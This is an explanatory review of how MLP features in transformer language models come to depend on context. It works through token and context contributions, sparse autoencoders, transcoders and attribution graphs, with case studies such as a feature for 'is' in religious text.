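# Context dependence of MLP features in transformer language models

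## How context reaches an MLP that sees one token position at a time

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward sublayer, which most researchers call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Units inside an MLP often respond to a property of the text that a person can describe, such as a particular word, a language or a topic, and such a unit is usually called a feature. Many features respond to a word in one kind of text but not to the same word elsewhere. This context dependence needs explaining because an MLP receives only the vector for one token position.

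The computation starts with an embedding, a vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP, and each sublayer adds its output to a running sum at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each candidate next token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

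Information passes between positions only through attention. An attention sublayer contains several heads. At position i, each head computes a weight a_ij for every position j up to and including i, and adds this vector to the stream at i:

Σ_(j ≤ i) a_ij x_j W_OV

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_OV is the head's learned weight matrix. The attention weights a_ij sum to one and depend on how well the vector at i matches the vector at j. To see what a model loses without attention, Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which. Adding MLPs would not give it access to earlier tokens, since each MLP would still compute a function of a single token.

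Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream at one position after a normalisation step. Each row of W_in holds the input weights of one hidden unit, or neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with x and adds a bias from b_in. The result is its pre-activation. The nonlinear function σ turns that number into the neuron's activation, which then multiplies a fixed vector of output weights from W_out. The MLP adds up these scaled vectors for all its neurons. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The GPT-2 models use GELU, a smoothed relative of it.

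Nothing in the equation refers to another position. If a neuron's activation at the word "is" depends on whether the passage is religious, attention must have already put some information about the passage into x, in the same layer or an earlier one. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) tests when this transfer matters by taking a trained GPT-style model and suppressing what attention brings from other positions, from a chosen layer onward. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, which suggests that much of the useful context is in place before the last MLPs run.

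### MLPs as key-value memories

Much of the work on what single MLP neurons detect builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues noted that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters but had been studied far less than attention. They described a neuron's input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights as a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. They sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly had shallow patterns, often a shared last word, while keys in layers 10 to 16 had more semantic ones.

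The examples for one key in layer 6 concerned the military and ended in "base" or "bases". This pattern fits a token-in-context feature, which fires on a particular token only in certain kinds of text. But the examples include only text on which the key fired strongly, so they don't show whether it also fires on "base" in text about baseball.

Geva and colleagues also deleted single tokens from the top examples of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the activation less in upper layers than in lower ones. This deletion removes the token at the MLP's current position but keeps most of its context, so the result suggests that activations in upper layers depend more on context. The test is crude because the MLP then works at the position of the previous token.

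The evidence about values was weaker. From layer 11 upward, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next token of the key's best example in up to 3.5% of cases. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but in the lower layers the agreement was close to zero. In at least 68% of examples, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its values, so a single value usually does not determine the layer's prediction.

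### Token contribution and context contribution

In the first layer, the residual stream that reaches the MLP contains the embedding of the current token and whatever attention has just added. Leave normalisation aside for a moment. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

pre-activation = token contribution + context contribution + bias

The token contribution comes from the current token's embedding, and the context contribution comes from other positions through attention. Attention also gives some weight to the current position, and that part of its output counts toward the token contribution. In models that add a position vector to the embedding, such as GPT-2, position contributes a further term. The context contribution can be split into one term per preceding token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this split to search for neurons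 that respond to the surrounding text.

A neuron's response to the sum depends on its bias. For example, a conjunctive ReLU neuron might receive 1.0 from the right token, 1.0 from the right context and a bias of −1.5, while a token-driven ReLU neuron might receive 2.0 from the token, 1.0 from the context and a bias of −0.5. We assume that a missing token or context contributes zero.

| What is present | Conjunctive neuron: sum → activation | Token-driven neuron: sum → activation |
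|---|---|---|
| Token and context | 0.5 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| Token only | −0.5 → 0 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Context only | −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Neither | −1.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |

The conjunctive neuron fires only when both contributions are present. The token alone is enough to activate the token-driven neuron, and the right context raises its activation from 1.5 to 2.5. The context alone also produces an activation of 0.5, so this neuron is not a pure token detector. Both neurons are context-dependent in the loose sense that their activations change with context, but only the conjunctive neuron computes something that a linear layer could not approximate well by adding a token effect to a context effect. In a real model, the wrong context may make a negative contribution, which can keep a neuron inactive even when the token's contribution is strong.

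The token and context contributions are not fully separate, because attention weights depend on the current token. Exchanging "is" for "was" changes what attention brings from the same passage. Many current models also use gated MLPs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) writes the activation in these MLPs as a product of two quantities, each with its own input weights. Each factor has a token part and a context part. If the token drives one factor and the context drives the other, the product is zero when either is missing, so the neuron requires both without needing a bias.

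Normalisation adds a further difficulty. The usual form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation before the MLP's weights apply. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this is a linear map plus a constant if the standard deviation is treated as fixed. But the standard deviation depends on every entry in the vector. If attention writes something irrelevant to the conjunctive neuron that raises the standard deviation by half, the two contributions shrink to about 0.67 each while the bias stays at −1.5. The neuron then stops activating, although nothing it responds to has changed. Removing the context contribution therefore means either keeping the old standard deviation or computing a new one, and the two methods can give different results.

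In later layers, the part of the residual stream outside the embedding no longer represents context alone. By the tenth MLP, it also holds the outputs of nine earlier MLPs, some of which depend only on the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that fire on one particular word or word piece, and they suggest that the model uses these to build an enlarged embedding. MLPs can also subtract token information. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, and found that over 80% of neurons dedicated to detecting particular tokens write a vector pointing away from those same tokens. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that the embedding's length stays near 3.1 throughout GPT-2 Medium while the rest of the stream grows from 6.3 to 9.7, but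 part of that growing remainder is information about the token. In later layers, it is safer to keep the token fixed and vary the passage around it, because any change must then come from context.

### Position, neighbours, grammar and topic

Context can mean anything from the previous word to the language of a whole document, and its most minimal form is position in the text. Voita and colleagues looked for neurons whose activation, treated as on or off, has high mutual information with position, and found some that fire in certain ranges of positions regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover every position. OPT adds position vectors at the input, so these neurons don't need attention to detect position. But a version they trained without position vectors also developed positional neurons, though with coarser patterns, and there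 the information can only have come through attention. Positional neurons also don't fit the key-value picture well, because they match no textual pattern and their output weights do not seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens.

Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 token detectors in the largest OPT model. Each detector fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of a few tokens, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firing, so context has almost no effect on when it fires. Using the same analysis, they also found neurons specialised for sequences of two and three tokens. A neuron that detects a two-token sequence needs attention to carry information about the first token to the second token's position.

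Gurnee and colleagues compared five existing GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, correlating neuron activations over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close match in the other models. One of these "universal" neurons is the clearest case of dependence on a neighbouring token, because it fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. The current token has little effect on it, so the information about the comma has to come from the previous position. Similar previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6.

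Grammar can depend on more distant words. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms, at all depths. These labels alone do not show that a neuron depends on context, since the token "dogs" is plural on its own. But a model needs other words to determine whether "base" is a noun or a verb, or which noun is the subject of a sentence.

The broadest kind of context is the topic or language of the passage. The universal neurons include one that fires throughout medical abstracts and many that fire on text in languages other than English. Researchers call a neuron a context neuron if it fires on most tokens in one kind of text, whatever the token.

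In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back neurons depend on earlier text in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2. They took 128 random neurons from each layer, found the 20 passages that activated each one most, and traced each activation back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The passages were at most 128 tokens long, so the method would have missed any longer-range dependence.

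### Neurons, learned features and pieces of weight matrices

A neuron is a built-in part of the model, with input weights, an activation and output weights. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect individual neurons to be interpretable. The historical objection is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described such neurons as polysemantic and proposed looking for better units of analysis.

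A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, it approximates a vector x by

ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc) W_dec + b_dec

and its training penalises having many nonzero entries at once. Each entry is an SAE feature, with a direction in the model's activation space. An SAE that works on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced and leaves open how the MLP produced it.

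A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder feature therefore has its own input weights, which a researcher can split into token and context contributions, as with a neuron. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP. Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features had no similar counterpart among the model's neurons, and they suspect that some are artifacts of the transcoder. A real feature spread over several neurons would also lack a single counterpart, so the finding is consistent with either explanation.

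Parameter subcomponents are pieces of the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. Training pushes these pieces to add up to the original matrix, with only a few mattering on any given input, so that the others can be removed without harm.

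Recent work has strengthened the case for interpreting individual neurons. On a standard set of tests, Ye and colleagues found native neurons about as interpretable as SAE features, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that they are as sparse a basis. Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*) goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. In a companion study of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the MLP's selected experts, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token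 but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if single neurons are readable, a full account of one prediction may still be very long.

### Activating examples, attribution and ablation

Activating examples are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher gathers the texts on which a feature fires most and looks for what they share. This can suggest a hypothesis, but if the same token and context always occur together in those texts, it cannot show which one the feature responds to. The researcher also needs to test the same word in other passages and other words in the same passage. Activating examples also reveal little about a feature's effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the token "John"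 both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an activation. For a first-layer neuron one can read the contributions straight off the sum. Elsewhere researchers often use gradients. Arora and colleagues score the token at position i by

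x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

that is, the token's input vector times the rate at which the activation m changes with it. The two ReLU neurons show where this works. When the token-driven neuron fires at 2.5, a gradient score gives 2.0 to the token and 1.0 to the context, and removing either one lowers the activation by exactly that amount. The conjunctive neuron, firing at 0.5, gets a score of 1.0 for each, yet removing either lowers the activation by only 0.5, because it cannot fall below zero. With the token alone the neuron is silent, its gradient is zero, and the score gives the token no credit for having brought it closer to firing. Attribution is thus least reliable for exactly the neurons that need token and context together. The circuit-tracing step in *ADAG* also treats attention weights as fixed, so a word that matters only by directing attention elsewhere gets no credit.

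Ablation removes or replaces part of the computation and measures what changes. Replacing the context contribution while keeping the token tests whether the feature depends on context. Setting the feature itself to zero, or to its average value, tests whether the model's output depends on the feature. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. The replacement value also matters, since an activation that never occurs in ordinary text may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the feature's role. A null result is weak evidence because another neuron may do the same work as the one removed. Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicate neurons within the same model and warn that redundant paths complicate ablation.

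All of these methods need a baseline for comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a simple classifier had to recognise properties of a text from a few features of Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.846 with SAE features and 0.827 with the model's neurons. With an untrained, randomly initialised transformer, it still scored 0.798.

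## A feature for the word "is" in religious and political text

Features that respond to a word only in certain kinds of text are easiest to study in a very small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found many token-in-context features. One fires on "the" in mathematical text, and another on the opening angle bracket in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

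Context-specific features help a language model predict the next word because the same word has different likely continuations in different contexts. The feature for "the" in general mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower feature for machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". These effects are easy to see in a one-layer model because its only MLP writes directly to the final residual stream.

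### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features, a pattern that Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three. One tends to fire on letters, one tends to fire on digits, and one fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Features for single tokens split in the same way. A small dictionary may have a feature that fires on every "P" at the start of a word, while a larger one has many "P" features for different contexts.

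This raises the question of whether a token-in-context feature is part of the model or only a product of the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues lean towards the first view. They argue that there is little reason for an MLP to use capacity on a feature that fires on every "P", because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without an MLP. The single "P" feature is more likely a combination of several contextual ones. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries merge.

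*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with six features uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty even though the model has no unit for blue squares. A feature for "is" in religious text could arise in the same way, with the token in place of the colour and the kind of text in place of the shape.

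Leask and colleagues also moved features between SAEs of different sizes, most of them trained on GPT-2 Small. Some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller one lacked. Others made the reconstruction worse by duplicating information the smaller SAE already had. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, as a blue-square feature would resemble separate features for blue and square. Larger SAEs therefore both find new features and combine old ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective.

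The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects feature splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes tests on small networks whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with a penalty of 0.1 or more but kept rising with a penalty of 0.01. Better training would not necessarily remove splitting, since *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives it from conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter subcomponents seem less prone to splitting.

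Some evidence suggests that SAE features reflect more than the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE still had many single-token features, but they could not make sense of most of the others. They also compared two models trained from different random starting weights. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, against 0.46 for the typical neuron. The features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although the same penalty could produce the same combinations twice.

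Readable features are weaker evidence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a control in which part of the SAE was frozen at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A partly frozen SAE did much worse in a separate test that used features to control a known circuit, so testing a feature's effects can be more demanding than testing its description.

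An SAE alone cannot show how the model combines the word "is" with a religious topic. The word and the topic might each push the neurons' activations in their own direction, with the two effects adding up, or some neurons might fire only when both are present, like the conjunctive neuron in the previous section. A large dictionary could assign a joint feature in either case, so a researcher has to trace how the model computes the feature to tell the two apart.

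### Finding candidates with F1

Researchers attempted this in early 2024, in a two-week project on five features. Four came from GELU-1L, a one-layer model with eight attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, trained on web text and Python code. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this model has 16,384 features, sixteen times the number of MLP neurons.

To guide their choice, they scored pairs of features and tokens by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Take the current token as a prediction of whether the feature fires. Precision is then the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that fall on that token. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Predicting that it fires on every "stop" has high recall, because it catches all the firings, but low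 precision, because "stop" often appears elsewhere. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sample of text contains "is" 1,000 times. Three invented features might score as follows.

| Feature | Firings | Firings on "is" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" in almost any text | 980 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "is" in religious text | 50 | 45 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
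| Most words in religious text | 1,000 | 45 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A high F1 suggests that a feature responds to one token regardless of context. A low F1 is ambiguous because a feature for religious text in general also scores low. High recall combined with low precision marks a token-in-context feature.

The researchers picked the feature for "is" in religious and political text, number 4958, largely at random. The audit led them to two others, a feature for "is" after "it" and a feature for the 't in words like "don't". They reported every feature they began to study, so they left out no failures, but five features are too few to represent all 16,384.

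### Tracing a feature through the MLP

An SAE feature is harder to trace than a neuron because it usually draws on many neurons at once. Let u_k be the input weights of neuron k, z_k its pre-activation, and w_k the weight that the SAE's encoder gives to that neuron. Before the SAE applies its own bias and ReLU, the feature's score is

s(x) = Σ_k w_k σ(z_k), where z_k = u_k · x + b_k

The researchers approximated this function by a linear one around an input on which the feature fires strongly. The slope of the approximation is the gradient

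v = Σ_k w_k σ′(z_k) u_k

Here σ′(z_k) is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current pre-activation, z_k. For GELU, the slope is close to one when z_k is far above zero and close to zero when z_k is far below, so neurons that are firmly off contribute almost nothing to the sum. This step, called MLP linearisation, turns the feature into a single direction v in the residual stream. A neuron's input weights already give such a direction, so the search for context-sensitive neurons in the next section needs no gradient.

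The rest of the method consists of dot products. If e_t is the embedding of token t, then v · e_t estimates how much t contributes when it is the current token. Computing this for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary gives a ranked list. For each attention head there is a second list, with scores

(e_t W_OV) · v

These scores estimate how much t would contribute if it appeared in the passage and the head attended to it. Multiplying a score by the attention weight gives a word's estimated contribution through that head.

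Because the lists cover the whole vocabulary, they can reveal responses that activating examples miss. One GELU-1L feature seemed to fire only on an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, mostly in code. The Hindi letter ह also ranked high on its list, and the feature fired on it, though less strongly, when the researchers put it in a prompt. But a high rank does not guarantee an effect. "Illustration" came first on the list for one of the heads that feed this feature, yet it seemed to have no effect in test prompts.

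### Where feature 4958 gets its context

Feature 4958 fires mainly on "is", and occasionally on other forms of "to be", in passages about theology or politics. Its list for the current token starts with "is", followed by other forms of the verb. Head 0 tends to attend from "is" to that same token, and its list also consists of forms of "to be", so its contribution also counts toward the token contribution.

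Head 4 supplies the context. In the passages the researchers examined, its contribution came from "spirit", "Plato" and the "ism" of words like "fundamentalism". Tokens that rank high for this head include "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death", "Divine" and "urrection", presumably the end of "resurrection". The researchers suggest that other token-in-context features may work the same way, with the embedding identifying the word and a few heads responding to a group of related words elsewhere in the passage.

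The tokens reported for head 4 are mostly religious or philosophical, so the political half of the label depends largely on the activating examples. The researchers checked their attributions by setting the embedding or the attention output to zero and measuring the change in the feature's activation. The attributions matched these measurements less closely for feature 4958 than for the other three GELU-1L features. Zeroing the whole attention output does not isolate the effect of context, because it also removes the information about "is" that head 0 passes on.

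Linearisation cannot show whether the MLP responds to the combination of the word and the topic or just adds their effects. The approximation v · x is a sum, so it always gives the word and the topic separate contributions, even if the neurons fire only when both are present.

The feature's effect on the next word is also unclear. The tokens it promotes most include "rael", which could complete "israel", and "manifested", which sounds vaguely biblical, but also "aroused" and the programming term "assertEquals".

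### "It is" and "don't"

The relevant context can also be a single neighbouring word. Feature 4542 fires on "is" after "it" and promotes words such as "advised" and "recommended", which fit phrases like "it is recommended that". Head 0 supplies the information about "it". Here the researchers kept the context and changed the token. The feature's activation fell from 1.90 on "is" in ". It is" to 0.15 on "are" in ". It are", so the context alone barely activates the feature. We would expect this drop if the MLP combines the two words, though the SAE's own threshold could produce a similar drop from a plain sum.

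Punctuation before "it" has a smaller effect, and the lists were misleading here. A full stop raised the activation from 1.82 to 1.90, but it ranked only 9,097th on the list for head 1, the head that seemed to respond to punctuation. The top of that list was odd fragments such as "stitial" and "undes". These did raise the activation in prompts, from 1.39 for "then it is" to 1.63 for "undes it is". A comma in the same place gave 1.73.

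Attribution fails more clearly on the 't feature, which fires on the 't of words like "doesn't" and more weakly on misspellings such as "dont". On one example, attention to the rest of the text, excluding the marker that opens it, appeared to contribute only 0.34. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with one from a prompt on which the feature did not fire, the activation changed by 1.12, which showed that attention mattered even though linearisation had made it look irrelevant.

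However, the replacement does not prove that the feature depends on other words, because one head appeared to attend to the 't itself, and replacing the attention output also removed that information. This is hard to check in ordinary text, where 't almost never appears without "don", "won" or a similar word before it.

### Where linearisation fails

The gradient describes the MLP near one input and can be quite different near another. The researchers measured this variation in GELU-2L, a two-layer model, using a feature for the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary. They took 48 examples spread over the feature's range of scores, calculated the gradient for each, and compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

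| Examples compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 24 highest-scoring with each other | 0.70 |
| 24 lowest-scoring with each other | 0.31 |
| Highest-scoring with lowest-scoring | 0.11 |

A gradient from a strongly activating example thus predicts the feature's behaviour fairly well on other such examples but poorly on the rest. This is a serious limitation for token-in-context features, which are context-dependent because they activate on a token in some contexts and not in others. Linearisation may explain why feature 4958 activates on "is" in a sermon, but it does little to explain why the feature stays inactive on "is" in a recipe.

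Adding the gradient to the residual stream also had uneven effects. For the 't feature, it raised the score by 2.9 on the word "testing" and by 6.1 on "dont", which already had a positive score.

Normalisation made attribution harder, because the results depended on whether the researcher held the standard deviation fixed or let the gradient pass through it. For the "it is" feature, holding it fixed put "is" at the top of the token list, but the attributions did not match the zeroing test. Letting the gradient pass through restored the match but produced a list of mostly unrelated tokens, so the more readable list was the less accurate one. For feature 4958, however, holding the standard deviation fixed gave the better match.

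In deeper models, a path can run through several MLPs, each with its own approximation error. There may also be too many connections to interpret. In GELU-2L, 512 features of the first MLP had connections to the apostrophe feature that were more than two standard deviations above the mean.

### Transcoders

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided using the gradient by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. The input weights of a transcoder feature, called its encoder vector, replace v, but unlike v they are the same for every input.

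Let z_i(x) be the activation of feature i in an earlier layer, d_i its output weights, or decoder vector, and g_j the encoder vector of feature j in a later layer. At the same token position, feature i contributes

z_i(x) × (d_i · g_j)

to the pre-activation of feature j. The activation depends on the text, while the dot product depends only on the trained weights. Suppose the dot product is 0.4. If feature i has an activation of 3 in one passage, it contributes 1.2. If it is inactive in another passage, it contributes nothing, but the connection between the two features is still 0.4. With a linearised MLP, both factors could change from one passage to the next.

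When the information comes from another position, the calculation includes the attention head's W_OV matrix and multiplies the result by the attention weight. Tokens can also be ranked in the same way, using g_j instead of v.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by working out what features respond to without reading the text that activates them. One was a token-in-context feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small. At the current position, its strongest inputs were features for semicolons. Attention brought in a feature for years from the previous token, one for surnames from the token before that, and one for an opening parenthesis from further back. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and the activating examples confirmed it.

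Transcoders may also be better than SAEs at finding features that depend on context. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. The samples are small, and the SAE was trained on the MLP's input, so the comparison doesn't extend to SAEs like the one for GELU-1L.

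They also applied transcoders to prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model has to complete with a later year. The current token is always "17", so any difference between prompts must come from context. An attention head in the tenth layer brings in the starting year, and features in the eleventh layer's MLP respond to certain ranges of years and promote the years that follow. When fewer than 24 units were left active in that MLP, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because that feature promoted all years about equally.

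However, the formula describes the transcoder rather than the MLP, and it takes the attention weights as given. Feature splitting also remains a problem, because transcoder training penalises active features much as SAE training does.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used essentially the same calculation to build attribution graphs, which trace a model's prediction on one prompt back to the input tokens. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

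A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w_(s→t) adds up all the paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, including paths through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. The edges leading into a feature then add up to its pre-activation.

A path through attention includes the attention weights for one prompt, so the path's weight would change in a different passage. This makes w_(s→t) less general than the fixed product in the transcoder formula.

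A graph computed with attention frozen does not explain why the model attends where it does. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an invented organisation, an 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows contributions from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and from features for being inside an acronym, but very little direct influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends. Similarly, a graph for feature 4958 could show head 4 bringing information from "soul" to "is", but not why head 4 attended to "soul".

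The approximation error is also large. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The graphs make up the difference with error terms, whose origin is unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that about 39% of the weighted influence in the graphs passes through these terms. Still, this was an improvement on using a separate transcoder for each layer, where the share is 63%.

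### Context that lasts beyond one token

A topic usually lasts for many words, but SAE training takes no account of this. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard training objective treats the features at successive tokens as independent. The objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each position. In Bayesian terms, minimising it means finding the most probable feature activations under a prior, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of separate priors:

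P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

Here z_t stands for all the feature activations at position t, R is the sparsity penalty and λ is its strength. Under this prior, a religion feature being active on one word does not make it more likely to be active on the next.

In real text, by contrast, Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding tokens, up to 100 of them, could account for as much as 80% of the variance in a model's activations at the current token. They then trained several kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and examined the features on short stories. The features mostly grouped tokens by word, such as the various uses of "and", rather than by the event they described. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features scored 0.54 against the fast-changing part of the activations and 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow-changing part.

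This may help explain why token-in-context features are so common. A separate topic feature would incur the penalty at every word of a passage. Merging the topic with the word saves one active feature at each word, as in the blue square example. If this explanation is right, some of the hundred or more features for "the" may come from the training objective rather than from the MLP.

But the objection has limits. A prior favors some solutions without ruling out others, and Bricken and colleagues found features that stay active through long stretches of base64 or DNA. The MLP also processes each position separately, so there is no exchange between positions inside it for an SAE trained on its activations to miss. The prior instead affects how the dictionary divides up information that attention has already brought in. The same argument applies to the transcoders described above, since their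 training objective is also a sum over separate positions.

Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. The predicted part scored 0.75 against the slow-changing part of the activations and 0.18 against the fast-changing part. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead reserves some of the dictionary for high-level features, which training encourages to stay similar on adjacent tokens, and leaves the rest to capture what changes from word to word. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that traces of an SAE feature remain in a model's activations after the tokens on which it fires.

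With a dictionary of this kind, feature 4958 might split into two features, one that stays active throughout a religious passage and one that fires on "is". These two features would be the simpler description if the MLP only adds the effects of word and topic. But if some of its neurons respond only to the combination, the dictionary would still need a feature for "is" in religious text to capture that part of what the MLP computes.

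## First-layer neurons that read the dialect or topic of a passage

Feature 4958 seemed to get its religious context through a single attention head. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, six of the twelve heads in the first layer (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) together produce something close to a weighted average over the preceding text, as Alex Gibson shows in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*. Some neurons in the first MLP use this average to respond to a property of the whole passage, such as whether its English is British or American, or whether it is about cooking or court cases.

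Like the token lists for feature 4958, Gibson's method covers the whole vocabulary. It uses the model's weights to calculate how each token would affect each neuron. It needs only one sample text, and it can find neurons that are inactive on that text.

### Splitting attention into position and content

A head turns the vector at the current position i into a query q_i, and the vector at each position j up to and including i into a key k_j. The attention score s_ij is their dot product divided by a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

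a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_(m ≤ i) exp(s_im)

In GPT-2's first layer, the vector at position j is the embedding of token t_j plus a position vector. If the key were also a sum of a token part and a position part, the score s_ij would be too, so exp(s_ij) would be a token factor times a position factor.

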